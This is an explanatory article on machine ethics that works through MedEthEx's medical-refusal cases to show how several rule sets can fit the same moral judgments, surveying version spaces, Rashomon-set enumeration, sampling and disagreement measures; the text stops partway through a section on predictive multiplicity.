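# Rule sets that fit the same moral judgments: computing them, measuring where they disagree, and deciding what an agent should then do

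## How a few judged cases leave many rule sets standing

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give computers a way to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Writing the moral rules by hand has turned out to be hard, partly because professional codes of conduct are too abstract to settle what to do in a particular case. So some researchers instead collect situations that competent people have already judged, and have a program work out general rules that reproduce those judgments. They hope the same rules will also handle situations that nobody has judged yet.

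A handful of judgments almost never picks out a single set of rules. Two sets can match every judgment made so far and still contradict each other about the next case. A program that keeps only one of them will still produce a verdict on that case, and its output won't show that the judgments gave no reason to prefer that verdict. A computer can instead list or sample the rule sets that fit and find the cases where they disagree. People disagree sharply about what an agent should do in those cases.

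### A patient refuses treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program built to advise on one kind of dilemma in medical ethics. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

The duties come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence (here, preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is reasonably free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. Anderson and colleagues score each action on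 each duty from −2 to +2. In this dilemma, the scores depend only on how much harm the treatment would prevent (none, some or severe), how much it would improve the patient's quality of life (not at all, somewhat or a lot), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible combinations.

Each of the 18 is a *case*, meaning a situation described only by the features that the rules can mention. The description leaves out the patient's age and how many times the carer has already asked, so two patients who match on harm, benefit and autonomy are the same case even if they differ in other ways. A *verdict* is the normative answer given to a case, which here is either accept or try again.

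MedEthEx received verdicts on four of the 18 cases. The verdicts rest on the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus.

1. Severe harm, large benefit, fully autonomous. A patient whose long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The verdict is accept.
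2. No harm, some benefit, not fully autonomous. A patient with a virus that will run its course anyway refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms, because he has heard a false rumour that the drug is unsafe. Accept.
3. Some harm, some benefit, not fully autonomous. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Try again.
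4. No harm, large benefit, not fully autonomous. A patient refuses simple and safe surgery to remove a very large growth from his face, and the doctor is convinced that the refusal stems from depression. Try again.

### Different rules, same four verdicts

A *rule set* is a collection of if-then rules that together give verdicts on cases. The principle that MedEthEx learned is one example: if the refusal is not fully autonomous, and there is either any harm or a large benefit at stake, try again; otherwise accept. A slightly different rule set replaces "any harm" with "at least some harm together with at least some benefit" and keeps the rest.

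Both rule sets give the right verdict in all four cases, so each is *consistent*, meaning that it reproduces every verdict given so far. But they disagree about a patient who, because of a false rumour, refuses an injection that would prevent a serious illness and otherwise leave her life exactly as it is. The carer should try again under the first rule set but accept her refusal under the second.

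MedEthEx found its rules by *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The user supplies background facts and both positive and negative examples of the relation to be learned. The program then searches for a hypothesis, a set of rules that together with the background facts implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For MedEthEx the relation was "this action is ethically preferable to that one", so each judged case supplied a positive example and, with the two actions swapped, a negative one.

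This task need not have a unique answer. *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011), which applies ILP to the design of norms, gives a toy example in which animals a and b fly, c doesn't, and the background knowledge lists a and b as birds. The rule "birds fly" fits these observations. If the rule language allows exceptions, "birds other than penguins fly" fits them too, because none of them involves a penguin. According to the survey *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021), one can construct situations in which infinitely many hypotheses explain the same positive and negative examples.

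The same thing happens in a less artificial setting. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes a program that learns, one conversation at a time, which of a customer-service chatbot's answers are unethical. After a single unethical answer, the program's hypothesis is that every answer is unethical, which fits the evidence. An acceptable answer then forces a correction. Two conversations later, the rules count an answer as unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or if it spreads a false belief. But the only answer marked so far as spreading a false belief had also exploited the customer's emotions, so a rule that required both spreading a false belief and exploiting emotions would have fitted just as well as the false-belief rule. The two rules would disagree about an answer that spreads a false belief without exploiting the customer's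 emotions.

### The version space

The idea of keeping all the candidates goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose *Version Spaces* (1977) presented an algorithm that represents all the rules consistent with the data so far and removes those that conflict with each new instance. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The procedure applies unchanged to ethics, where each new verdict eliminates every rule set that would have given the opposite verdict.

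The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rule sets that the learner can consider, and the *version space* is the set of those consistent with the verdicts the learner has heard. A case is a *settled case* if every rule set in the version space gives it the same verdict, and an *open case* if at least two of them differ. The open cases form the *disagreement region*. Whether a case is open depends on the hypothesis class as well as on the verdicts heard, so two learners who have heard the same verdicts can have different open cases.

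MedEthEx is small enough that one can count its version space by hand, though larger problems need algorithms. Anderson and colleagues did not count rule sets, so the figures here are calculated from their published table of the four cases. Two rule sets are treated as the same if they give the same verdict on all 18 cases, even if they are worded differently.

### No restriction on the rules

The broadest hypothesis class includes every possible assignment of verdicts to cases. With two possible verdicts on each of 18 cases, it contains 2^18 = 262,144 verdict functions. Each judged case eliminates the half of the remaining functions that give the wrong verdict on it. After four judged cases, 2^14 = 16,384 functions remain, because each of the 14 unjudged cases can still receive either verdict.

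The judged cases eliminate about 94 per cent of the candidates, but the survivors split evenly on each of the 14 unjudged cases. This is true even of an easy case, such as a fully autonomous refusal of a treatment that would prevent no harm and bring no benefit. For every surviving function that gives accept here, another gives try again and matches it on the other 17 cases, so 8,192 survivors give each answer. The same pairing works for the other 13 unjudged cases.

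The four verdicts have therefore taught this learner nothing about the cases that weren't judged. The carer should obviously leave the patient alone when the treatment would do nothing, but we know that from something other than the four judgments. Judging more cases wouldn't settle the remaining ones either. Even if 17 of the 18 cases were judged, two functions would remain, one for each possible verdict on the last case.

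### Monotone rule sets

We can also require a rule set to be *monotone*, which means that strengthening a consideration in favour of a verdict never reverses that verdict. If the carer should try again when some harm is at stake, they should also try again when the harm is severe and everything else is the same. Similarly, increasing the benefit can't change the verdict from "try again" to "accept", and making a refusal fully autonomous can't change it from "accept" to "try again".

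Such a rule set can be written as two rows of three entries, one for each level of harm. The first row covers refusals that are not fully autonomous, and the second covers those that are. Each entry gives the smallest benefit at which the carer starts trying again. It can be "none" (try again even with no benefit at stake), "some", "large" or "never". As the harm gets worse, the entries in a row can only stay the same or move towards "none". At each level of harm, the second row's entry can't be closer to "none" than the first row's. Only 175 of the original 262,144 functions meet these conditions.

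Then the verdicts come in.

Case 1 has the most harm and the most benefit that a fully autonomous refusal can have, and the verdict was accept. Every other fully autonomous refusal gives the carer less reason to try again, so the verdict on all nine must be accept. The second row must therefore be "never, never, never", but the first row can still take any of 20 forms.

In case 2, the judgment is to accept a refusal that is not fully autonomous when there is no harm and some benefit. With no harm and no benefit, there is even less reason to press the patient, so the refusal should be accepted then too. The first entry in the remaining row must be "large" or "never". This leaves 16 rule sets.

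Case 3 has some harm and some benefit, and its verdict is "try again". Three other combinations have at least that much of both (some harm with large benefit, severe harm with some benefit, and severe harm with large benefit), so their verdict must also be "try again". The second and third entries can now be some/some, some/none or none/none. With two options for the first entry, that leaves 6 rule sets.

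In case 4, the judgment is "try again" when there is no harm and a large benefit, which fixes the first entry at "large". This doesn't settle any other case, but it reduces the number of remaining rule sets from 6 to 3.

| Verdicts received | Consistent functions, no restriction | Consistent rule sets, monotone only | Settled cases out of 18, monotone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262,144 | 175 | 0 |
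| Case 1 | 131,072 | 20 | 9 |
| Cases 1 and 2 | 65,536 | 16 | 11 |
| Cases 1 to 3 | 32,768 | 6 | 15 |
| Cases 1 to 4 | 16,384 | 3 | 16 |

The three survivors all accept every fully autonomous refusal. For the rest, they differ like this:

| Try again, if the refusal is not fully autonomous, when there is | Some harm, no benefit | Severe harm, no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| a large benefit, or at least some harm with at least some benefit | accept | accept |
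| a large benefit, or severe harm, or at least some harm with at least some benefit | accept | try again |
| a large benefit, or any harm | try again | try again |

So 16 cases are settled and 2 are open. In both open cases, a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous turns down a treatment that would prevent harm without otherwise improving her life. A monotone learner is forced to answer "try again" in an open case only if some case judged "try again" gives the carer no stronger reason to try again on any count. Cases 3 and 4 don't qualify because both involve some benefit, which the open cases lack. The learner is forced to answer "accept" only if some case judged "accept" gives at least as much reason to try again on every count as the open case does. Case 2 doesn't qualify because it involves no harm, and case 1 doesn't because the refusal is fully autonomous. Of the four ways to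 decide the two open cases, the monotone condition rules out only trying again for some harm but accepting for severe harm.

The same four verdicts settle none of the 14 unjudged cases without the restriction and 12 with it. They generalise only when combined with the assumption about what rules may look like. How far they generalise also depends a good deal on which cases the ethicists happened to judge. If the ethicists had started with the mildest fully autonomous refusal (no harm, no benefit, accept) instead of the man with the antibiotic, that verdict would have eliminated only one of the 175 monotone rule sets and settled no other case.

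### Where the restriction comes from

The monotone condition says that if an action was right in one case, and a new case favours it at least as strongly on every duty, the action is right there too. Anderson and colleagues described this as a commonsense inference and did not defend it at any length. Their program's rules satisfy the condition automatically. Each rule is a list of minimum values, one per duty, for how far the first action must outscore the second (a minimum can be negative, which lets the first action trail by a little). If a case meets all the minimums, a case that favours the first action at least as strongly on every duty meets them too.

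The assumption looks fairly safe for this dilemma, but it is a moral claim that somebody could reject. Perhaps a carer may press a misinformed patient about a moderate risk but should hold back when the patient is dying and terrified, because further persuasion would only be cruel. A defender of the assumption would answer that the patient's terror is a separate consideration, and that harm still counts in favour of trying again once the description includes that terror. This answer seems right, but accepting it means admitting that the 18 cases were too coarse, because a learner given only harm, benefit and autonomy can't tell the frightened patient from the calm one.

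Rule learners in general need some such assumption. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) notes that the space of hypotheses in ILP is infinite unless someone restricts it, and calls restrictions on the hypotheses themselves *language bias*. These can limit the form of the rules (how many rules, how many variables, which terms may appear) or their behaviour. The monotone condition restricts behaviour, and MedEthEx meets it by restricting form. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from strict consistency with the instances. By that definition, the unrestricted learner, with its 16,384 functions, has no bias.

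A learner can instead allow every function and prefer some over others. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* contrasts the two approaches using decision trees. These can represent any true-or-false function of their inputs, so a decision-tree learner rules none out. It favours small trees over large ones, and its choice also depends on how it searches. The tree it chooses answers all 14 unjudged cases. But the other 16,383 functions still fit the ethicists' judgments, so the cases stay open in the sense defined above, and a different preference would give different answers.

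### When the restriction is too tight

A restriction can also rule out every rule set. Suppose the learner may use only one rule for trying again, with one condition each on harm, benefit and autonomy, and accepts in every other case. No such rule fits the judgments. It would have to apply in case 3 (some harm, some benefit) and case 4 (no harm, large benefit), so its harm condition must allow "no harm" and its benefit condition must allow "some benefit". But then it also applies in case 2, where the verdict was accept.

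Weighted sums fail as well, which is more surprising, since weighing duties against each other is how many people would describe the carer's problem. Give harm, benefit and autonomy the weights α, β and γ, add up each action's weighted scores, and choose the action with the higher total. In case 1, trying again is ahead by 4 points on harm and 4 on benefit, and accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy. Accepting won, so

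3γ > 4α + 4β.

In case 3, trying again is ahead by 2 on harm and 2 on benefit, accepting is ahead by 2 on autonomy, and trying again won. So 2α + 2β > 2γ, or, doubling both sides,

4α + 4β > 4γ.

Put together, these require 3γ to be greater than 4γ, which is impossible unless respect for autonomy has a negative weight, and cases 2 and 4 exclude that too. Anderson and colleagues rejected linear weights as not expressive enough for the relations between duties, and their own table bears them out. (Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as a program that adds up weighted duties, which doesn't match the 2006 article.)

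However, whether this version space is empty depends on a seemingly minor choice about scoring. The current scale puts the two actions 3 points apart when a refusal is fully autonomous and 2 points apart when it isn't. If the 3-point gap were 10 points instead, weighted sums would fit all four verdicts, and varying the weights could reproduce each of the three monotone rule sets.

Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, considered this a fundamental difficulty for the learning programs of their day. If the designer fixes a poorly suited language in advance, the program may be unable to describe the right concept and so unable to learn it. They suggested a framework in which the program extends its own language, using several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. Such an extension can help when no rule set in the current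 language fits the judgments. It can't settle a case on which the consistent rule sets already disagree, because all of them remain consistent, and the added ones may disagree about cases that had seemed settled.

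## Listing, counting and sampling the consistent rule sets

Counting by hand worked for the 18 medical cases because each monotone rule set can be written in six table entries. With forty yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible cases, and the version space can contain billions of rule sets. A program then has to compute its results without listing every rule set, or at least skip most of the search.

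### Storing only the edges

*Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) describes Mitchell's proposal to store only the two edges of the version space. One edge, S, holds the most specific consistent rule sets, and the other, G, holds the most general. In the medical example, one rule set is more general than another if it has the carer try again in all the same cases and at least one more.

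The procedure for updating these *boundary sets* is called candidate elimination. Before any verdicts, S contains only "never try again" and G contains only "always try again". Suppose the ethicists begin with case 3 (some harm, some benefit, not fully autonomous), where the verdict was to try again. G already fits this verdict, but S doesn't, so the program generalises "never" by the smallest step that a monotone rule set allows, to "try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is at least some harm and at least some benefit". Next comes case 2 (no harm, some benefit, not fully autonomous), where the verdict was to accept the refusal. S already fits, but "always" is now wrong, so the program narrows it as little as possible, to "try again only if there is at least some harm or a large benefit".

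Case 1 then adds to G the requirement that the refusal not be fully autonomous, and case 4 adds large benefits to S. The edges are now two of the three rule sets that survived the hand count, and the third lies between them. The principle that MedEthEx learned is G's only member, so it is the one of the three under which carers press patients most often.

The edges are enough to classify a new case. The case is open if some member of G gives "try again" and some member of S gives "accept", and settled otherwise.

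Monotone rule sets are unusual in that each edge of a non-empty version space has exactly one member. With other hypothesis classes, G can become very large even if the rules are simple. Suppose a hospital wants to learn which of forty safeguards (consent, encryption, a named recipient and so on) must be in place before it may share a patient's record. Each candidate rule is a list of required safeguards. The ethics board permits sharing in a case where all forty are in place, then forbids it in twenty more cases. The first of these lacks only safeguards 1 and 2, the second lacks only 3 and 4, and so on. Each of these twenty verdicts shows that the rule requires at least one of the two missing safeguards, but doesn't show which. A most general rule requires exactly one from each pair, so G has 2^20 = 1,048,576 members after only 21 verdicts. S still has one member, the list of all forty.

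Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, cites David Haussler's 1988 work on this problem and avoids the growth by keeping S but replacing G with a list of the negative cases. In the hospital example, to find out whether any consistent rule would permit sharing in a new case, the program removes from the forty-item list the safeguards that the new case lacks, then checks that each of the twenty forbidden cases still fails the shortened list. This takes twenty checks instead of a million. Hirsh's method runs in polynomial time when the features have values arranged in tree-shaped hierarchies, which covers simple lists like this one.

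### Asking a solver about one case

The hospital's check is a special case of a more general test that doesn't need edges. A solver checks whether any rule set in the hypothesis class fits all the existing judgments plus a hypothetical answer of "try again" on an unjudged case. It then repeats the check with "accept" instead. If it finds a rule set both times, the case is open, because the two rule sets disagree about it. If it finds one for only one of the answers, the case is settled. If it finds none for either answer, the version space was already empty.

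For the patient who refuses an injection because of a false rumour, the solver can return MedEthEx's principle when "try again" is added as the answer and the member of S when "accept" is added, so the case is open. For a fully autonomous refusal with no harm or benefit at stake, the solver finds no consistent rule set when "try again" is added, because case 1 already settles the answer as "accept".

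Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) base their account in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* on the question the solver answers here, which they call the consistency problem: does any concept in the class fit a given set of positive and negative examples? They show that a program can reason tractably with a version space if and only if it has an efficient algorithm for this problem. This result extends to classes whose boundary sets are exponentially large, infinite or not well defined.

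For monotone rule sets, the solver only has to compare pairs of judged cases, which is quick. But if the learner is limited to two or three rules, each a conjunction of conditions, deciding whether any such rule set fits the judgments is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows.

The test returns one rule set on each side, so it also doesn't show how many rule sets are on each side. The split could be even, or it could be one against a billion.

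### Searching for every rule set

A program can try to get the numbers by listing every consistent rule set. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) do this for a wider collection than the version space, called a *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models whose score is within a chosen limit. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the way different models can explain the same data about equally well.

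Their program starts from a list of candidate rules that a standard data-mining algorithm has collected. Each rule has the form "if these features are all present, answer yes". A rule set S is any selection from the list, and it gives a case the answer yes if at least one selected rule applies, and no otherwise. Its score is

f(S) = ℓ(S) + λ|S|,

where ℓ(S) is the share of the N judged cases that S gets wrong, |S| is the number of rules in it, and λ is the price of each rule. The Rashomon set contains every S with f(S) ≤ θ.

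If λ is small enough that λk < 1/N and the limit θ is set to λk, the Rashomon set consists of exactly the rule sets that reproduce every verdict and have at most k rules. A rule set with even one wrong verdict scores at least 1/N, which is over the limit. A rule set with no wrong verdicts scores λ|S|, which is within the limit exactly when |S| ≤ k.

The search is a *branch-and-bound* search, which means that it builds solutions piece by piece and abandons a partial solution once nothing built on it could qualify. The program numbers the candidate rules and extends a selection only with higher-numbered rules, so it reaches each selection by a single path. Adding a rule can repair a wrong "no", but it can never repair a wrong "yes", because the rule that applied to that case is still there. The share of wrong yeses plus the price of the rules so far,

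b(S) = ℓ_p(S) + λ|S|,

is therefore a floor under the score of S and of everything that grows out of it. If b(S) is above θ, the program discards the whole branch. There is also a look-ahead bound. Any extension costs at least another λ, so if b(S) + λ is above θ, the program can stop extending S, although S itself may still qualify.

A third bound, on the number of rules, is wrong as printed. It subtracts the penalty for the rules already in S from the limit, then compares the remainder with the total number of rules instead of the number still to be added. Applied as printed, it would discard some valid rule sets. However, the published counts match those of exact methods that don't use the bound, so the error seems not to have affected the results of those runs.

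The medical example illustrates the pruning (the figures are again calculated from the published table of four cases). Each candidate rule for trying again sets a minimum for harm and a minimum for benefit, and applies either to all refusals or only to those that are not fully autonomous, which gives 18 candidate rules. With k = 3 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 0.15, which is below 1/4. There are 987 ways to select one, two or three of the 18 rules. But 11 of the rules apply to a case that the ethicists answered with "accept", so the program discards any selection that contains one of them. This leaves 63 selections, of which 11 fit all four verdicts.

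Those 11 rule sets amount to three different ways of answering the 18 cases. Six are wordings of MedEthEx's principle, four are wordings of the most specific rule set, and one is the rule set in between. Most of the repetition comes from redundant rules, such as a rule about severe harm beside a rule that already covers any harm. When there is some harm and no benefit, 6 of the 11 wordings have the carer try again, but only 1 of the 3 ways of answering does. To measure how divided the version space is, a learner has to merge the duplicates first, and with a trillion possible cases it can't do so by comparing every answer.

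Large collections are hard to count. Ciaperoni and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that listing the Rashomon set is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm does that quickly in general. But on small problems with 30 candidate rules, the pruning helps enormously.

| Data set | Rule sets found | Branch and bound | General-purpose solver | Same search without pruning |
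|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 21 | 0.010 s | 10.3 s | over 12 hours |
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 15 | 0.006 s | 26.5 s | 8.4 hours |
| Voting (party of US voters) | 364 | 0.022 s | 2.1 s | 8.3 hours |
| Credit (credit scoring) | 2,807 | 0.068 s | 18.8 s | 8.7 hours |

These experiments tested speed, and the rule sets they found are not necessarily accurate. For the credit data, the limit on the error rate plus a penalty of 0.1 per rule was 0.8, so a set of three rules could get half the cases wrong and still qualify. Answering no to everybody would be wrong in only about 44 per cent of cases. An ethics learner would need a far lower limit, which would also make the search easier, because the number of qualifying rule sets grows exponentially as the limit rises.

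Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, had earlier enumerated rule lists, a more structured kind of model. A rule list is a chain of "if", "else if" and a final "else", and the first condition that holds decides the answer. Exceptions are easy to write because each rule takes precedence over those below it. The program, CorelsEnum, builds lists from the top down and abandons a partial list once the errors that later rules can't correct exceed the limit. It keeps only the current branch of the search in memory, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of lists it finds.

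On the COMPAS data, with 6,489 people and lists of at most three rules including the final "else", CorelsEnum produced 23,354 lists in 1,058 seconds with no effective limit on error. An older method, which finds the best lists one after another and has to store them all, had found 40 when it timed out after 6,021 seconds. There were 5,679 lists within nine percentage points of the best list's error and 11,446 within ten. The number jumps because the list that predicts "no" for everyone has an error of 44.8 per cent, against 34.8 for the best list, so a tolerance of ten points admits it and many other lists that are no more accurate. Ciaperoni and colleagues say rule sets should be harder to enumerate than rule lists because the order in a list allows more pruning.

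### Sampling instead of listing

When the collection is too big to list, a program can divide it into random cells and list only one. Ciaperoni and colleagues use odd-or-even conditions to create the cells. For each condition, the program picks a random group of candidate rules and keeps only the rule sets that contain an odd number of them (or an even number, chosen at random). Each condition halves the collection on average, and j conditions divide it into 2^j cells. To estimate the collection's size, the program lists the rule sets in one cell and multiplies their number by 2^j, then repeats this with fresh conditions and takes the median. To draw a sample, it looks for a cell of manageable size and picks a member at random.

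The unrestricted version space of the medical example is a convenient check on the estimate. Each of its 16,384 members is determined by its answers to the 14 unjudged cases. Ten independent odd-or-even conditions on those answers leave exactly 16 members, and multiplying 16 by 2^10 (1,024) gives the correct total. These conditions split more structured collections less evenly, so the program has to repeat the estimate.

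In theory, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Ciaperoni and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.9 in their experiments, so the guaranteed probability was only at least 10 per cent. The results were much better than this, and on the credit data the method estimated 2,810 rule sets when the true number was 2,807. A quicker method, which keeps a small random sample of partial rule sets at each stage of the search, estimated 2,465. With loose limits, both methods scaled far better than listing every rule set, and the largest Rashomon sets in the experiments had around 100 million members. With tight limits, plain branch and bound was often faster than the random-cell method.

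A sample is good enough for broad descriptions. For one Rashomon set of 2,003 rule sets, samples of 400 showed almost the same reliance on each feature as the full set. A sample is much less reliable for finding open cases, because a case is open if even one rule set disagrees with the rest. If one rule set in a thousand disagrees about a case, a random sample of 400 from a very large collection has about a 67 per cent chance of including none that disagree. A sample can therefore prove that a case is open but not that it is settled, while the two solver calls can prove either.

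### Rules with variables

The rules so far use a fixed list of features. First-order rules contain variables, so they can describe relations between any number of people or things. For example, a rule might be "a doctor may tell Y about X's diagnosis if X has named Y as next of kin". Inductive logic programming was designed for such rules, but it is usually used to find one good rule set.

*The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) describes a typical case. An answer set program is a logic program that can have several alternative sets of conclusions, so it suits defaults and exceptions. The user supplies a language bias, and ILASP uses it to generate a finite set of permitted rules. Any subset of these rules is a candidate program, so a hundred permitted rules give 2^100 candidates. The first two versions of ILASP translate the learning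 task into a program for an answer set solver, then read from the solver's output a shortest candidate that covers the examples.

A user can get more programs from a learner like this by forbidding the program just found and running the learner again, but this soon becomes slow if there are many. Deciding whether a case is open requires only one program per run. ILASP can take each judged case as an example with its own attached facts, so a user can add the new case first with one verdict and then with the other. The case is open if both tasks have a solution. The set of permitted rules must not be too large, because none of the ILASP versions that Law and colleagues describe works well with a large one.

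*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to rules that carry a degree of certainty, such as a rule that a medicine relieves vomiting with certainty 0.7. The paper proves that its two algorithms are sound and complete. One returns a solution and the other a minimal solution, so neither lists the alternatives. Completeness still matters, because a learner that sometimes misses an existing solution could make an open case look settled. On randomly generated tasks with ordinary rules, the implementation outperformed ILASP.

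A program can also describe the whole version space without listing its members. *Delaying the choice of bias* (Sebag, 1996) gives a polynomial-size implicit description of all the hypotheses that fit the data and cover at least one training example. Sebag calls this a disjunctive version space. The hospital's rule shows how such a description can stay small. Comparing the permitted case with each of the twenty forbidden ones gives twenty short lists of the safeguards that separate them: 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and so on. A rule is consistent exactly when it requires at least one safeguard from every list. There are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the twenty lists describe them all in forty entries. To find out whether some consistent rule permits sharing in a new case, the program checks whether the case has at least one safeguard from each list.

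The program can also classify cases more or less strictly without further learning, as Sebag points out. In the hospital's case, it could require both safeguards from each list, which makes it more cautious about permitting a case, or it could let a case fail one or two of the lists, which allows for mistaken verdicts.

Variables make even these comparisons computationally demanding. To check whether a rule about ten people applies to a case involving ten people, a program may have to try up to 3,628,800 ways of pairing them off. Sebag and Rouveirol (1997), in *Tractable Induction and Classification in First Order Logic via Stochastic Matching*, try only a random sample of the possible matchings. The user chooses the sample size and so controls how much computation learning and classification require. They report good accuracy with little computation on a problem from organic chemistry. However,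 the program might miss the one matching that shows a rule applies.

A learner can also draw whole programs at random. It starts with a prior, which usually favours short programs, and moves from one program to another by small random edits. It accepts or rejects each edit so that, in the long run, it visits each program in proportion to its probability. Duplicates appear here too. Without a limit on the number of rules, 48 selections of the 18 candidate rules fit the four medical verdicts. If every extra rule halves the prior probability, MedEthEx's principle gets 60 per cent of the total, although it is only one of three ways of answering the cases.

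### When the verdicts contradict each other

Suppose a second ethicist answers "accept" for a misinformed patient whose treatment would prevent severe harm and bring some benefit. In case 3, treatment would bring the same benefit and prevent less harm, and the verdict was "try again". No monotone rule set fits both verdicts, so the version space is empty and any method that requires perfect consistency returns no rule set.

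People who judge real cases do disagree, and they also get tired and misread descriptions. So a learner that wants to use their verdicts usually has to settle for rule sets that are nearly consistent. With the scoring formula above, one can raise the limit to θ = m/N + λk in order to admit m errors. But this no longer means "at most m errors and at most k rules". A rule set with j errors, where j is at most m, now qualifies if

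|S| ≤ k + (m − j)/(Nλ).

A rule set can therefore have another 1/(Nλ) rules for each error it avoids. This is more than k, so some much longer rule sets are included.

Allowing for errors can greatly reduce the number of settled cases. If a monotone rule set is allowed to get one of the original four verdicts wrong, a hand count like the earlier one shows that the number of rule sets rises from 3 to 49 and the number of settled cases falls from 16 to 4. The four cases still settled are those that two different verdicts support. For instance, cases 3 and 4 each imply that the carer should try again when some harm and a large benefit are at stake and the refusal is not fully autonomous, so that answer holds even if one of the two verdicts is mistaken. One wrong verdict in four is a high error rate, and a learner with hundreds of verdicts could allow a few errors with a much smaller loss of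 settled cases.

Of the 49 rule sets, 46 get exactly one verdict wrong, and in 36 of those it is the verdict on case 1, the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic. That verdict constrained all nine fully autonomous cases, so dropping it admits more rule sets than dropping any other. It is no more doubtful than the other verdicts.

*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) describes a more selective way to handle inconsistent data. The learner builds a separate version space for each piece of information and intersects them, so it can loosen the space for a doubtful verdict and leave the others strict. For example, if the carer might have misjudged the harm by one level, the space for that verdict can also include rule sets that would fit it if the harm were one level higher or lower.

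ILASP handles noise by attaching a penalty to each example. It searches for the program that minimizes length plus the penalties for the examples it fails to cover, so a verdict that every ethicist shares can be given a larger penalty than a hasty one. If the penalty for case 1 is so high that every rule set must match its verdict, but a rule set may still miss one of the other three verdicts, then 13 monotone rule sets remain and 11 of the 18 cases are settled.

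## Measuring how far the rule sets disagree on new cases

The number of consistent rule sets is a poor guide to how much they disagree. A thousand rule sets might differ only about a situation that comes up once a decade, while two might contradict each other about half of next week's patients. To measure the disagreement, a program has to compare the rule sets' verdicts on new cases, and it can add up the differences in several ways.

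In both open cases in the medical example, a patient makes a less than fully autonomous decision to refuse a treatment whose only benefit would be to prevent harm. The treatment would prevent some harm in one case (the "some-harm case") and severe harm in the other (the "severe-harm case"). Under MedEthEx's principle, which is one of the three monotone rule sets, the carer tries again in both cases. Under the middle rule set the carer tries again only in the severe-harm case, and under the most specific one in neither. The figures for this example are again calculated from the published table.

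### Open cases, votes and pairs

The simplest measure is the share of cases that are open, which is 2 of 18, or 11.1 per cent. Without the four judged cases, it is 2 of 14, or 14.3 per cent.

This measure treats a case on which one rule set in a million dissents in the same way as an even split. The vote on each case shows the difference. In the some-harm case, one rule set has the carer try again and two have her accept. In the severe-harm case, it is two against one. If p is the share of rule sets that have her try again, the *entropy* of the vote is

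H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when all the rule sets agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. A split of one third to two thirds gives 0.918 bits, so the two open cases have the same entropy even though their majority verdicts are opposite.

New verdicts can only remove rule sets, so they never turn a settled case into an open one, but they can raise the entropy of a case that stays open. After the ethicists had judged cases 1 and 2, 16 monotone rule sets remained. In the some-harm case, 2 of the 16 had the carer try again, which gives an entropy of 0.544 bits. The verdict on case 3 left 6 rule sets, including both of those 2, so the entropy rose to 0.918 bits, even though the same verdict settled four cases.

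One can also compare the rule sets in pairs. If the carer tries again under k of the m rule sets in a given case, then k(m − k) of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs disagree about that case. MedEthEx's principle and the most specific rule set differ in both open cases, and the middle rule set differs from each of them in one. On average, a pair disagrees on (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3 cases, or 7.4 per cent of the 18.

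On all these measures, the same four verdicts leave much more disagreement if the learner drops the monotone condition:

| Measure | Monotone (3 rule sets) | No restriction (16,384 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open cases | 2 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Entropy of the vote on each open case | 0.918 bits | 1 bit |
| Mean disagreement between two distinct rule sets | 1.33 cases | 7.00 cases |
| Largest disagreement between two rule sets | 2 cases | 14 cases |

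### How much depends on the rule set in use

Often an agent acts on a single rule set, and the people affected may want to know how much depended on that choice. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of this. They start from a baseline model h₀, here the most accurate one, and consider every competing model whose error rate on the data is at most ε higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competitor contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. For n people, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

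ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

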